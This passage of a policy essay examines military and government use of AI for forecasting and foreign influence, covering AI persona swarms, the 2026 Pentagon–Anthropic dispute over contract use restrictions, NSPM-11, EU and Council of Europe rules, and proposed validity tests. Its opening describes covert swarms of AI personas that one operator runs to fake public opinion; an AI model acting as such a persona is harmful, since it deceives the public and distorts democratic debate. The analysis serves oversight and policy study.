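An AI could also influence people without winning any arguments. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, a 2025 preprint, Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues warn about groups of AI personas that a single operator controls. Each persona could have its own history, opinions and writing style, and could spend months in an online community before mentioning politics. People often judge what is normal or safe to say by what others seem to think. Someone who sees 30 apparently unconnected neighbors condemn a politician may change sides or keep quiet. Journalists and officials who read the same posts could mistake them for public opinion.

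One-to-one experiments do not measure this effect, although Special Operations Command asked for something closer to it than to a long private conversation. Language models also let fake accounts avoid the repeated text that made many of them easy to spot.

The main doubt about AI-written persuasion is whether it would reach an audience. The covert accounts that Twitter and Meta removed in 2022 drew almost no response, and better writing alone would not have changed that. Platforms can also look for accounts that post at the same moment or are technically linked, whatever they write. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that AI is unlikely to affect election results much in the near future, and worries more about a gradual loss of trust in institutions. Fake crowds could contribute to that loss even if they persuaded nobody, because people who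 know that such crowds exist have a reason to dismiss real ones.

Reports from AI developers confirm that states have tried to use the developers' models for influence, but they don't show that the attempts worked. In May 2024 OpenAI reported covert campaigns by Iranian, Chinese and Russian actors and found that none had been particularly successful, according to The Intercept. Models have improved greatly since then, so that finding is weak evidence about current campaigns. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues cited reports, including one that Anthropic published in September, that political campaigns and covert operations were using AI to talk with members of the public.

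AI developers can see what users ask their models to write, but usually not who reads it or whether it changes anyone's mind. Platforms can see who reads a post but may not know which model wrote it. If the operator of an influence campaign runs an open model on its own computers, neither developers nor platforms can easily see its planning. To estimate how well these campaigns work, developers and platforms would have to combine their records, and someone would still have to measure whether opinions changed.

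## The 2026 dispute over limits in Pentagon AI contracts

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, drop two restrictions from its contract, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon excluded Claude from its supply chain. The company sued, and its main case was still open in November. Neither restriction mentioned foreign audiences, so the Pentagon could have used Claude for most of the overseas work in this history without violating them.

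### From contract to blacklist

The Pentagon began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. For national security work, the company loosened its usual terms but kept the two restrictions.

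Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the appeals court's account of the dispute. In January 2026, Secretary Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until February 27 to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26.

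The next day Hegseth publicly ordered the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that this label lets the government shut a company out of defense contracts because of potential vulnerabilities, such as spying or sabotage. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

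That deadline fell at the start of September. On September 11, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was still moving its classified work to other models.

In May the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* mentions the announcement but doesn't name the companies or give the terms of the agreements. Given Hegseth's January order, the agreements probably allow any lawful use in some form, but a company could still have negotiated limits.

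### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the Pentagon had based its action on two different laws.

| Law | Court | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252, with a narrower definition of supply-chain risk | Federal district court in San Francisco | The judge set the designation aside on August 27 |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, with a broader definition | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | The judges upheld the designation, 2–1, on September 25 |

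The San Francisco judge had already provisionally blocked the first designation on March 26, according to Anthropic's (2026) brief to the appeals court. But on April 8 the appeals judges refused to suspend the second designation while they considered it. Anthropic had given them evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The judges called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and were more reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict.

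The September ruling depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Under the 2018 law, a product poses a supply-chain risk if someone could manipulate how it is built or run in a way that stops it from working. The two judges in the majority held that the person doesn't need a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it had no back door or remote "kill switch" for Claude. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

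Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that neighboring words in the law, such as "sabotage", limit "manipulate" to deceptive and subversive acts. In her view, Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

Her warning is hard to dismiss because leading developers all train their models to refuse some requests. Under the majority's reading, almost any of them could fit the definition, and a company's safety from the label would depend mainly on the secretary's judgment. The majority did set one limit in principle, agreeing that the Constitution protects Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety. But it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views.

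On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Vincent reported on October 21 that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials had backed the request. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, the law scholar Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress's own words indicate which threats it meant.

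The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Those cases show that a rehearing is possible, but judging how likely it is also requires knowing how many such rulings the court let stand.

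### Who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary, but the public has no comparable control over the executives of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

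The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic might interfere with an operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael cited the company's ability to change Claude's guardrails and an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive mission abroad. According to media reports in the court record, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defense contractor, about the January 3 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding.

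A company could address the fear of interference without giving up use restrictions. It could forbid certain uses while promising not to alter or switch off a model in service without the Pentagon's agreement. If the Pentagon broke the restriction, the company could go to court or decline to renew the contract. That would protect soldiers who depend on the model during a mission, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks a company should have no say over lawful uses.

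The main argument for restrictions is that the law can lag behind what AI makes possible. When agencies buy personal data without a warrant, they rely on Supreme Court rulings from the 1970s, long before a machine could read everyone's records. The Pentagon does not count such purchases as mass domestic surveillance, so under an "any lawful use" term, an analyst could use a model to search the data for likely protesters unless another rule prevented it.

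Accountability to voters also works poorly for secret programs, because voters cannot hold a government responsible for what they do not know about. Filipinos and most Americans learned of the Pentagon's campaign against a Chinese vaccine about three years after it ended. But a company's executives may know little more than the public, and may have commercial reasons for objecting to one use and accepting another.

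The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the barred purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the restrictions would have done little to hinder it at first. But a statement of intent would not bind a later secretary, which is a good reason to want the restrictions in a contract.

Borderline cases are a more serious difficulty. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed definition. Suppose an AI chooses 50 targets and an officer approves the list, with ten seconds to check each one. A company might call that autonomous warfare, while a commander might say that a human made every decision. Leaving the question open in the contract could lead to an argument in mid-operation, which the Pentagon wanted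 to avoid.

Even if the Pentagon was right to insist on its term, it could have ended the contract normally and hired someone else. Notice & Comment, a law blog, points out that the Pentagon instead used a rarely invoked security law. The majority accepted this as a "clean break" that spared the secretary a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. But it also greatly increased what other companies could lose by refusing the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's contract was worth $200 million, and the company told the court it could lose several times that.

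### What the restrictions left out

The first restriction protected Americans, so it would not have applied to a model built to predict which Pakistanis would join a protest, or to the simulations of "entire societies" that Special Operations Command wanted for testing its campaigns, if those societies were foreign.

Anthropic's second term concerned weapons that act without human control. An AI version of Vietnam's hamlet grades would probably have complied with it, because people would still have chosen which hamlets to bomb, even though that choice was the great mistake.

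Neither term would have stopped soldiers from using Claude to write the posts that told Filipinos China's vaccine was fake. Anthropic's contract may have had other terms on deception or influence, but none came up in the public dispute. A contract that requires only lawful use gives foreigners little extra protection, because federal law does not require the Pentagon to tell them the truth.

A company would understandably choose these two limits, because mass surveillance at home and autonomous weapons alarm American voters, employees and customers. Few of them will ever see a misleading post in Tagalog. No one represented the people most exposed to influence operations, just as no one represented the people under study when the State Department reviewed foreign research after Camelot.

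### The 2024 framework

A company's contract would matter less if the government had firm rules of its own. President Biden issued such rules in October 2024 in a national security memorandum, NSM-25, and an accompanying framework. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) covered AI in national security systems, including systems already in use, whether agencies bought or built it.

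The framework prohibited some uses outright. Agencies could not use AI to profile or track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech. They also could not use it to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to take humans out of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The framework classified other uses as "high-impact", such as labeling a person a suspected terrorist when the label could affect that person's liberty. Agencies had to assess the risks of these uses, test the systems and keep a record of their use.

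A successor to Total Information Awareness would have faced obstacles under these rules. If it flagged travelers as threats, it would have been a high-impact system, and its developers would have had to address the question of false alarms, which DARPA never answered. But the rules were mainly about harm to individuals whom an AI singles out. The prohibitions on profiling and biometrics would not have covered a model that estimates opinion in a foreign town or a persuasive article aimed at that town, because neither names or tracks individuals.

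### What NSPM-11 changed

President Trump replaced the 2024 memorandum with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5, 2026, three months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. NSPM-11 also rescinded the "associated guidance", which included the framework, and has no list of prohibited and high-impact uses comparable to the framework's. The administration said in a fact sheet that the old memorandum imposed "ideological mandates" and made the military dangerously dependent on single suppliers.

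| Subject | What NSPM-11 requires | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Control by companies | Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without federal approval | Whether a model trained to refuse some requests breaks the rule |
| Speech and surveillance | Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance | What counts as censorship or surveillance |
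| Termination | Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies | How many refusals make a pattern |
| Governance | Officials must issue a policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days | Whether the public will see it |

The clause on control by companies covers what a company is able to do, such as switching off a model, so contracts can still include use restrictions. But the clause prevents a company from suspending service, which is the quickest way to respond when a customer breaks its terms. The company could therefore be left with no way to enforce a restriction except a lawsuit, which might take years and require evidence that the government has classified.

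The termination clause adds to the pressure because it also covers work as a subcontractor, so a company that insisted on a veto could lose business with agencies that had no dispute with it. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year when national security requires it. They must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require them to tell Congress.

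The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, because the law already forbids it. If an agency's lawyers conclude that the agency can buy location data without a warrant, the memorandum gives an analyst no clear reason to stop. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. That is fair of this clause but not of the whole memorandum, which also makes commanders and agency heads answerable for protecting civil liberties and orders new methods for testing AI.

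The ban on censorship could matter more for influence operations. Special Operations Command wanted AI agents that would "suppress dissenting arguments" online. If an agent got a critic's account removed, or buried the critic's posts under hundreds of replies, that might count as censoring free speech. The sentence that bans censorship is not limited to Americans, but the next one mentions the rights of "American citizens", so a government lawyer could argue either way about whether the ban protects foreigners. Like most such directives, NSPM-11 gives no one a right to enforce it in court, so a foreign critic could not ask a judge to settle the question.

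The memorandum otherwise has no rule on influence operations or modeling foreign populations. An agency could follow every clause and still build a simulated population of Filipinos, test false messages on it and publish the most effective ones.

### The policy due in September

The 90 days ended on September 3. By then, the interagency Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office were supposed to issue the new governance policy, including reporting requirements. A classified annex and an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons were due the same day.

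It is not publicly clear whether the governance policy exists. The memorandum does not require officials to publish it, so the lack of a published policy is only weak evidence that they missed the deadline. The best public clue to its likely content is an instruction to stay close to the rules for other federal AI systems "to the extent appropriate", a phrase that leaves room for large exceptions. Agencies' older policies may also have remained in force for a time, since NSPM-11 tells agencies to revise them only after the new guidance is issued.

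Because the 2024 framework's lists were public, a senator, a journalist or an AI company could compare a program with the prohibitions and ask why it was going ahead. If the new policy is secret, a company that has replaced its own restrictions with "any lawful use" may not know which government rules apply to its model.

A president can easily change rules set by memorandum. The Biden framework lasted less than 20 months, and Trump's successor could rescind NSPM-11 just as quickly.

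### How far a use restriction can reach

A use restriction can take effect without action by Congress or a court. The developer can also train the model to refuse when an officer asks for something the restriction forbids. None of the earlier programs had a safeguard like this. Galtung could decline his invitation to Camelot, but SORO could look for another sociologist, and he had no way to stop the Army's own tools from working.

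The Pentagon can look for another supplier too. NSPM-11 orders agencies to adopt models from several companies faster, and the May agreements gave the Pentagon eight to choose from. When one company refuses, the Pentagon loses some time and money and then carries on. Anthropic's refusal delayed any use of AI for the two barred purposes only if its rivals' models were worse at them or came with their own limits.

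If most leading developers insisted on the same restriction, the Pentagon would find it much harder to avoid. The idea has some support inside rival companies, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side in their personal capacities. But a company that insisted on the restriction would risk the same designation, and the Pentagon could still adapt an open model, which NSPM-11 encourages.

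Developers would also have to find out when a customer breaks the rules, and the Maduro episode suggests that this is hard. Anthropic reportedly raised concerns about the operation with a contractor, and the Pentagon then used that conversation as evidence against the company. On a classified network, a developer may not see the prompts or how the answers are used.

Influence operations make this harder still, because an improper request can look ordinary. A soldier who asks for ten short posts in Tagalog about vaccine safety could be working on an honest health campaign or a deceptive one. The request doesn't show whether the posts will appear under the Pentagon's name or under the name of an invented Filipino. A restriction on covert influence would therefore need to forbid specific conduct, such as hiding the sponsor or making false health claims, and let an inspector with a security clearance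 compare the model's logs with what the military published.

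## The governance mechanisms compared

The table compares the nine cases by what each tried to predict, how well it did, who objected and who could stop it.

| Case | What it tried to predict | How well it worked | Who objected | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Camelot, 1964–65 | Revolutions, and what would prevent them | Never made a forecast | Scholars in Chile, the State Department | The defense secretary, who cancelled it |
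| Hamlet grades in Vietnam, 1967–73 | Nothing; it classified hamlets by security | Tracked security fairly well, but bombing low-graded hamlets made them less secure | Mostly later critics; villagers had no way to | The military |
| Total Information Awareness, 2001–03 | Who was planning an attack | No results on false alarms | Journalists, privacy groups, senators | Congress, which exempted foreign intelligence |
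| ICEWS, from 2007 | Crises in whole countries | Well for continuing crises, poorly for new ones | A few critics of its accuracy | The Pentagon, which paid for it |
| Human Terrain System, 2007–14 | How local people would react to operations | Most commanders approved; nobody measured the effect on violence | Anthropologists | The Army and Congress |
| Simulated populations | What people would post, answer or do | Roughly right on some averages, poor on individuals | Researchers who tested them | The funder or buyer |
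| Online influence campaigns, from 2008 | Which messages would change foreign opinion | No public evidence of the effect | Diplomats, Facebook, some legislators | The White House, which ended the vaccine posts |
| AI persuasion | How far a message would move opinion | About ten points in paid conversations, almost nothing when hidden in ordinary chats | Researchers | AI developers and platforms, in part |
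| Contract dispute, 2026 | Nothing; it concerned limits on use | Not applicable | Anthropic | The Pentagon could change supplier; the courts have not finished |

None of these programs ended because a test had shown its predictions were wrong. McNamara cancelled Camelot over a dispute between departments, the Americans stopped using the hamlet grades when they left Vietnam, and the Army closed the Human Terrain System when its brigades went home. Congress came closest with Total Information Awareness (TIA), because it asked for evidence that the system would work, and DARPA had no evidence on false alarms.

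There is also no public evidence that the military measured how the bombing, the field teams or the fake accounts affected populations while it was using them. Economists measured the effects of the bombing four decades later.

The cases differ most in how much protest they caused, which depended more on what outsiders could see than on the harm done. Camelot caused an international scandal before its fieldwork even began. The hamlet grades helped planners choose which villages to bomb, but target selection was secret and nobody in those villages could object. Oversight that relies on complaints will therefore miss some of the worst programs. Apart from the platforms that removed fake accounts, every party that stopped any of these activities was part of the US government.

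### Clearance, funding bans and ethics review

Outside clearance requires an agency to get approval from an office it does not control. The State Department's council, set up after Project Camelot, restrained the Pentagon but also gave agencies a reason to classify their work.

An agency can also decide that a review does not apply. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes a 2012 Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons. In 2019, the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had yet been required to undergo this review. Someone other than the agency should therefore decide which projects need review.

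Officers who run influence operations may object that clearance takes too long. The delay matters when they must answer a false story within hours, but not in a year-long campaign such as the one against the Chinese vaccine.

A funding ban has more force, because officials break the law if they spend the money anyway. Congress used one against TIA and another against the Pentagon's foreign news websites. Both times, much of the work continued under other names, and in TIA's case it continued in secret and without the program's privacy safeguards. Congress could make a ban harder to escape by describing the forbidden activity instead of naming a program, for example by forbidding spending on news articles that conceal the military's role. Lawyers would argue over the definition, but renaming a program would not be enough to avoid the ban.

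Ethics review has a narrower use. A board could protect the people whose interviews or survey answers go into a simulated population, at least if someone could identify them from the data. It would not protect the audience for the finished messages, because boards review what researchers do to participants. A command could also avoid the board by treating the work as operational, as the Human Terrain System's managers largely did.

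Extending the boards' job to cover foreign audiences would be difficult. Academics who can judge a consent form have no special ability to judge a military campaign, and most lack security clearances. A more modest change would keep the boards' present role but apply it to more companies. The Pentagon could require any company that sells it a simulated population to go through two ethics reviews, as DARPA required of its SocialSim contractors.

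### Notice to legislators and limits in contracts

Notice lets the defense committees know what the military is doing, but they can't discuss a classified plan with voters or most outside experts, and they have no veto. Notice can even protect a bad program, because officials can answer later criticism by pointing out that Congress knew. The vaccine campaign does not show whether notice works, since the committees may not have heard about it.

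The value of a notice depends largely on what it must contain. Toh and Ayoub point out that President Biden's 2024 framework required agencies to keep a list of their high-impact AI uses but not to give it to Congress. In 2025, Congress began requiring the Pentagon to report every waiver of its directive on autonomous weapons, including the reasons for the waiver and its duration. A similar rule for influence operations could require a report on the accuracy record of any model used to help choose the messages.

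Contracts can restrict how the military uses a model, even in secret programs, but the 2026 dispute showed the limits of these restrictions. The Pentagon can switch suppliers, the developer may not see how the military uses its model, and nobody elected the company's executives.

In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues that Congress should set the limits. Otherwise a company, the president's lawyers and the courts will each claim the right to decide what counts as unlawful surveillance. A law would also bind every supplier and user, not just the parties to a contract.

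### What the EU AI Act bans

The European Union has gone furthest in this direction. Its AI Act was the first law to prohibit particular uses of AI outright, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Three of the banned uses resemble programs in this history.

The ban on manipulation covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions, all of which must hold:

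- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses one of the three kinds of technique.
- The technique has the aim or effect of distorting people's behavior, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The distorted behavior causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

If a European government's trade ministry had used a language model to write posts calling a Chinese vaccine fake, all four conditions would probably hold, even if the ministry had not meant to hurt anyone. The posts would be deceptive and meant to make people refuse the vaccine, and refusing the only vaccine available could kill them. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives another example that is close to the fake Filipino accounts: AI systems that impersonate a person to mislead others about that person's identity.

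A site like the Pentagon's Entorno Diario would be much harder to ban. Its facts were mostly accurate, and a slanted article about a mine is unlikely to cause the reader significant harm. The Commission also says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly.

The Act separately bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a way likely to cause significant harm. One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that uses migrants' discontent to push them toward extremist views.

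The ban on social scoring covers AI systems that rate people or groups over time by their social behavior or personal characteristics, including predicted ones. It applies only if the rating leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or in an unrelated setting. An AI version of the hamlet grades would raise the question of whether the ban applies, because it would rate groups and a low rating could lead to bombing. A government lawyer might reply that the grade measured an area's security, not its residents' behavior.

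The third ban, on crime prediction, is harder to trigger because it applies only when a system assesses a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. A system can still support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. TIA's designers wanted to search for purchases of bomb materials, among other things, and a court might count such a purchase as one of those facts. The ban also concerns individuals, so it would not cover a forecast that a city will riot.

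### The military exclusion

None of these bans applies to an army's own operations. The current text of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", regardless of who uses them. A contractor that runs fake accounts for an army would therefore also be outside the Act. Changes in July 2026 added bans on AI-generated sexual images made without consent and on child abuse material, but left the military exclusion unchanged.

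Another clause exempts systems not supplied in the EU if their output is used there only for military or security purposes. On its face, this would exempt propaganda that a foreign army generates with AI and aims at Europeans, so the Act would not protect them from a campaign like the one Filipinos experienced.

A company that sells simulated populations to both advertisers and armies must follow the Act, because its product has civilian uses. But an army that buys the same product does not have to follow the Act when using it for defense, according to a passage reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. If the army later lends its system to the police, the Act applies to how the police use it.

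A government could try to avoid the Act by labeling domestic work as national security. The EU's highest court defines the term broadly enough to include preventing activities that could seriously destabilize a country's political or social structures. Ordinary policing, including protection against threats to public security, remains under the Act. A campaign to calm mass protests could plausibly count as either national security or policing, and Verfassungsblog notes that national and public security are difficult to separate in practice.

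A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides how far its own public authorities can be fined. Anyone can complain to a regulator, but people who do not know that an AI system has targeted them have no reason to. When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the bans in early 2026, about six months after they became enforceable, no regulator had announced any action under them.

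### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with more members than the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires countries to seek to protect their democratic processes when AI is in use, including people's "ability to freely form opinions" (Council of Europe, 2024). They must also consider banning uses of AI that they judge incompatible with human rights or democracy. These duties are relevant to influence operations, but the treaty has two large exceptions.

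The first is that "matters relating to national defence" are entirely outside it. An explanatory report, also from the Council of Europe (2024), traces this wording to the organization's own statute, which excludes defense from its work. The report adds that other international law still applies to military AI.

The exception for national security is more limited. Countries do not have to apply the treaty to AI that protects their security interests, but they must still follow human rights law and respect their own democratic institutions. The treaty's explanatory report says that security measures which interfere with human rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) therefore overstates the exception when it calls it a blanket exemption. But the critics have a point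 about enforcement. Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer quoted by SecurityWeek, doubts that anyone could effectively enforce principles with so many caveats. The condition about democracy also protects only a country's own institutions, so it would not stop a security agency from interfering in a foreign debate.

The treaty may not be in force yet. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, as the Council of Europe explained when Canada and Japan signed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, but only one ratification, made in May 2026 by the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member state.

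### International law in peace and war

*Recital 24* (Mishcon de Reya) justifies the AI Act's military exclusion partly by describing public international law as the "more appropriate legal framework". But that framework has few clear rules for influence operations in peacetime.

The most useful summary is *The Oxford Statement on International Law Protections in Cyberspace*, from ELAC, an Oxford University institute that studies ethics, law and armed conflict. More than 100 international lawyers have signed it. It sets out what they believe the law already requires, but governments have not agreed to it. Katz (2021), in *Information Operations in International Humanitarian and Criminal Law*, notes that the statement defines an information operation broadly. Any use of digital resources to change or reinforce attitudes counts, including an honest public health campaign. An operation is unlawful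 only if it breaks some other rule.

The signatories say that in peacetime, governments must not violate another country's sovereignty or intervene in its affairs. They also must not spread propaganda for war, or hatred that incites violence. An earlier Oxford statement, summarized in the blog post *Interference* (2020), adds a duty not to harm another country's elections by cyber means. This duty covers the information voters receive.

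The rule against intervention may not cover misleading propaganda. In a 1986 case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice treated coercion as the defining feature of unlawful intervention, and a misleading article can persuade people without coercing anyone. The Philippines could argue that lies about a vaccine during a pandemic violated its sovereignty, but the outcome would be uncertain.

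Human rights law has a different gap. The Oxford lawyers cite false claims about COVID-19 vaccines as an example of harmful information, and they say governments must not run operations that violate the rights to life and health. But they say governments owe this duty only to people "within their jurisdiction", and a Filipino reading a post in Manila would not normally be within American jurisdiction. The Philippine government had a duty to protect its people from such campaigns, but it did not know who was behind this one.

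Some of the rules are clearer in war. Armies may deceive enemy forces, but they must not encourage others to break the laws of war, and they must respect and protect medical staff and aid workers. The 1986 judgment applied the first of these limits to psychological operations, finding that the United States had encouraged violations by giving Nicaraguan rebels a manual on psychological warfare. Individuals can also be prosecuted for the most extreme messages, such as a public call for genocide.

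International declarations on military AI add little. The best known is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of countries have endorsed. It covers systems that help officers make decisions as well as weapons, so it would probably include a simulated population. Countries that endorse it promise to test such systems and train the people who use them. But the promises are not legally binding, and none concerns deceiving foreign publics.

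The United States could forbid its military from specific conduct abroad, such as spreading false health claims, without waiting for other countries to do the same. It already forbids its military from secretly influencing Americans, and did not wait for China to adopt that rule. A serious objection to a stronger ban is that only law-abiding countries would obey it, and secrecy means one government cannot easily verify that another has stopped. But even if China continued, the United States could still answer its propaganda with accurate statements.

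### A test of validity

A model can be lawful and still be wrong. To guard against that, the Pentagon could require a program to pass a validity test before anyone acts on its output. For a simulated population, the test could work like this:

1. The developer records how the simulation expects people in the country to answer 50 questions in a coming survey. An evaluator outside the program keeps a sealed copy.
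2. The evaluator chooses a simple baseline and a pass mark in advance. The baseline could be the country's most recent poll, repeated unchanged.
3. When the real answers arrive, the evaluator scores both forecasts and reports the result, good or bad.
4. In a separate trial, the evaluator randomly assigns people to see a message the simulation chose, a message the staff chose, or no message.

Suppose the simulation is off by an average of five points and the old poll by six. That difference could be luck, so the evaluator should also count the questions on which the simulation came closer. If the two were equally good, the simulation would come closer on 32 or more of the 50 questions only about 3% of the time, so 32 is a reasonable pass mark. This calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but people who distrust the army may also distrust the police, so the questions should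 cover many subjects. For conflict forecasts, the evaluator would score new conflicts separately.

The trial of messages takes the most resources. If the staff's message leaves 45% of people opposed to a project and the simulation's message leaves 47% opposed, the evaluator would need about 9,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A command could spread these people over several campaigns. If the command still found no advantage in the simulation's messages, the simulation would probably not be worth much.

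Testing a false message on the public could cause the harm the evaluator wants to prevent, so the trial should use volunteers who are told afterward which messages were false. Their reactions would not show exactly how a hidden message works in ordinary life. But if a command cannot test a message without deceiving people at risk, it has a good reason not to send that message.

The Army's headset program shows how much skipping basic tests can cost, though some officers will say that a war can't wait for a survey. Toh and Ayoub report that the Army awarded Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented reality headsets. Auditors later found that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would find the headsets comfortable in battle. The program had cost about $1.5 billion by the time a congressman revealed that most soldiers in a test had reported at least one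 physical impairment.

A more serious problem is that a successful test could make a system more dangerous. If a simulation had correctly identified the most effective lie about Chinese vaccines, Filipinos would have been worse off than if the simulation had been useless. Validity tests protect commanders from bad tools, but the people who receive the messages need other protections.

### Who could test a classified system

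Developers should not evaluate their own work, but the Pentagon has often relied on them to do so. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2022 review by the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. The review found that contractors left basic details of their algorithms out of the forms meant to check compliance with the Pentagon's AI principles. The department lacked the staff and tools to check compliance itself and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor".

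The Pentagon's operational testing office is more independent of the people who buy and use a system. But it concentrates on weapons and oversees 268 of them, and Secretary Hegseth halved its staff. President Trump's 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, promises new capacity for independent evaluation and a dedicated test range. According to Nguyen, the memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. This would help only if officials counted accurate forecasts as part of reliability, because a simulation could follow every command and still be wrong about what Pakistanis think. The memorandum also keeps accountability with commanders and agency heads, some of whom will want the system to pass its tests.

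The Government Accountability Office would be a better choice to hold the sealed forecasts, because it works for Congress and already audits the Pentagon's influence programs. It would need to hire statisticians or use a group of cleared scientists such as JASON. Congress told the Pentagon to make an office responsible for measuring its influence operations, and that office could run the trials.

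An evaluator can score a forecast without knowing how the model works, which makes classification less of an obstacle. Independent researchers already conduct large public surveys in many countries. If the developer submits its forecasts before the researchers release their results, the evaluator needs only the forecasts and the published answers. This would also avoid sending pollsters abroad without telling them that they work for the military, which could make people afraid to answer surveys, as Camelot did in Chile.

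Public surveys do not cover every village or armed group, and a simulation might pass in the capital but fail in areas pollsters cannot reach. The evaluator should report a pass only for the kinds of people and questions in the test. Developers often replace their models, so each new version would need new questions.

### Naming the sponsor

Disclosing the sponsor lets people judge a message for themselves, without a regulator deciding whether it is true. The sponsor's name would have to appear with every post and advertisement, not just on an "About" page.

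The European Commission's guidelines describe duties to label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest, and to tell people when they are talking to a machine. None of these disclosures reveals who paid for the message or why. The labeling experiment described earlier suggests that the speaker's purpose matters more to people than whether the speaker is an AI.

Secret operations cannot use full disclosure, and in a country such as Iran secrecy can protect readers. A law could allow exceptions for such places if someone outside the command approved each one and the military disclosed its role after a fixed number of years.

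### One system, two populations

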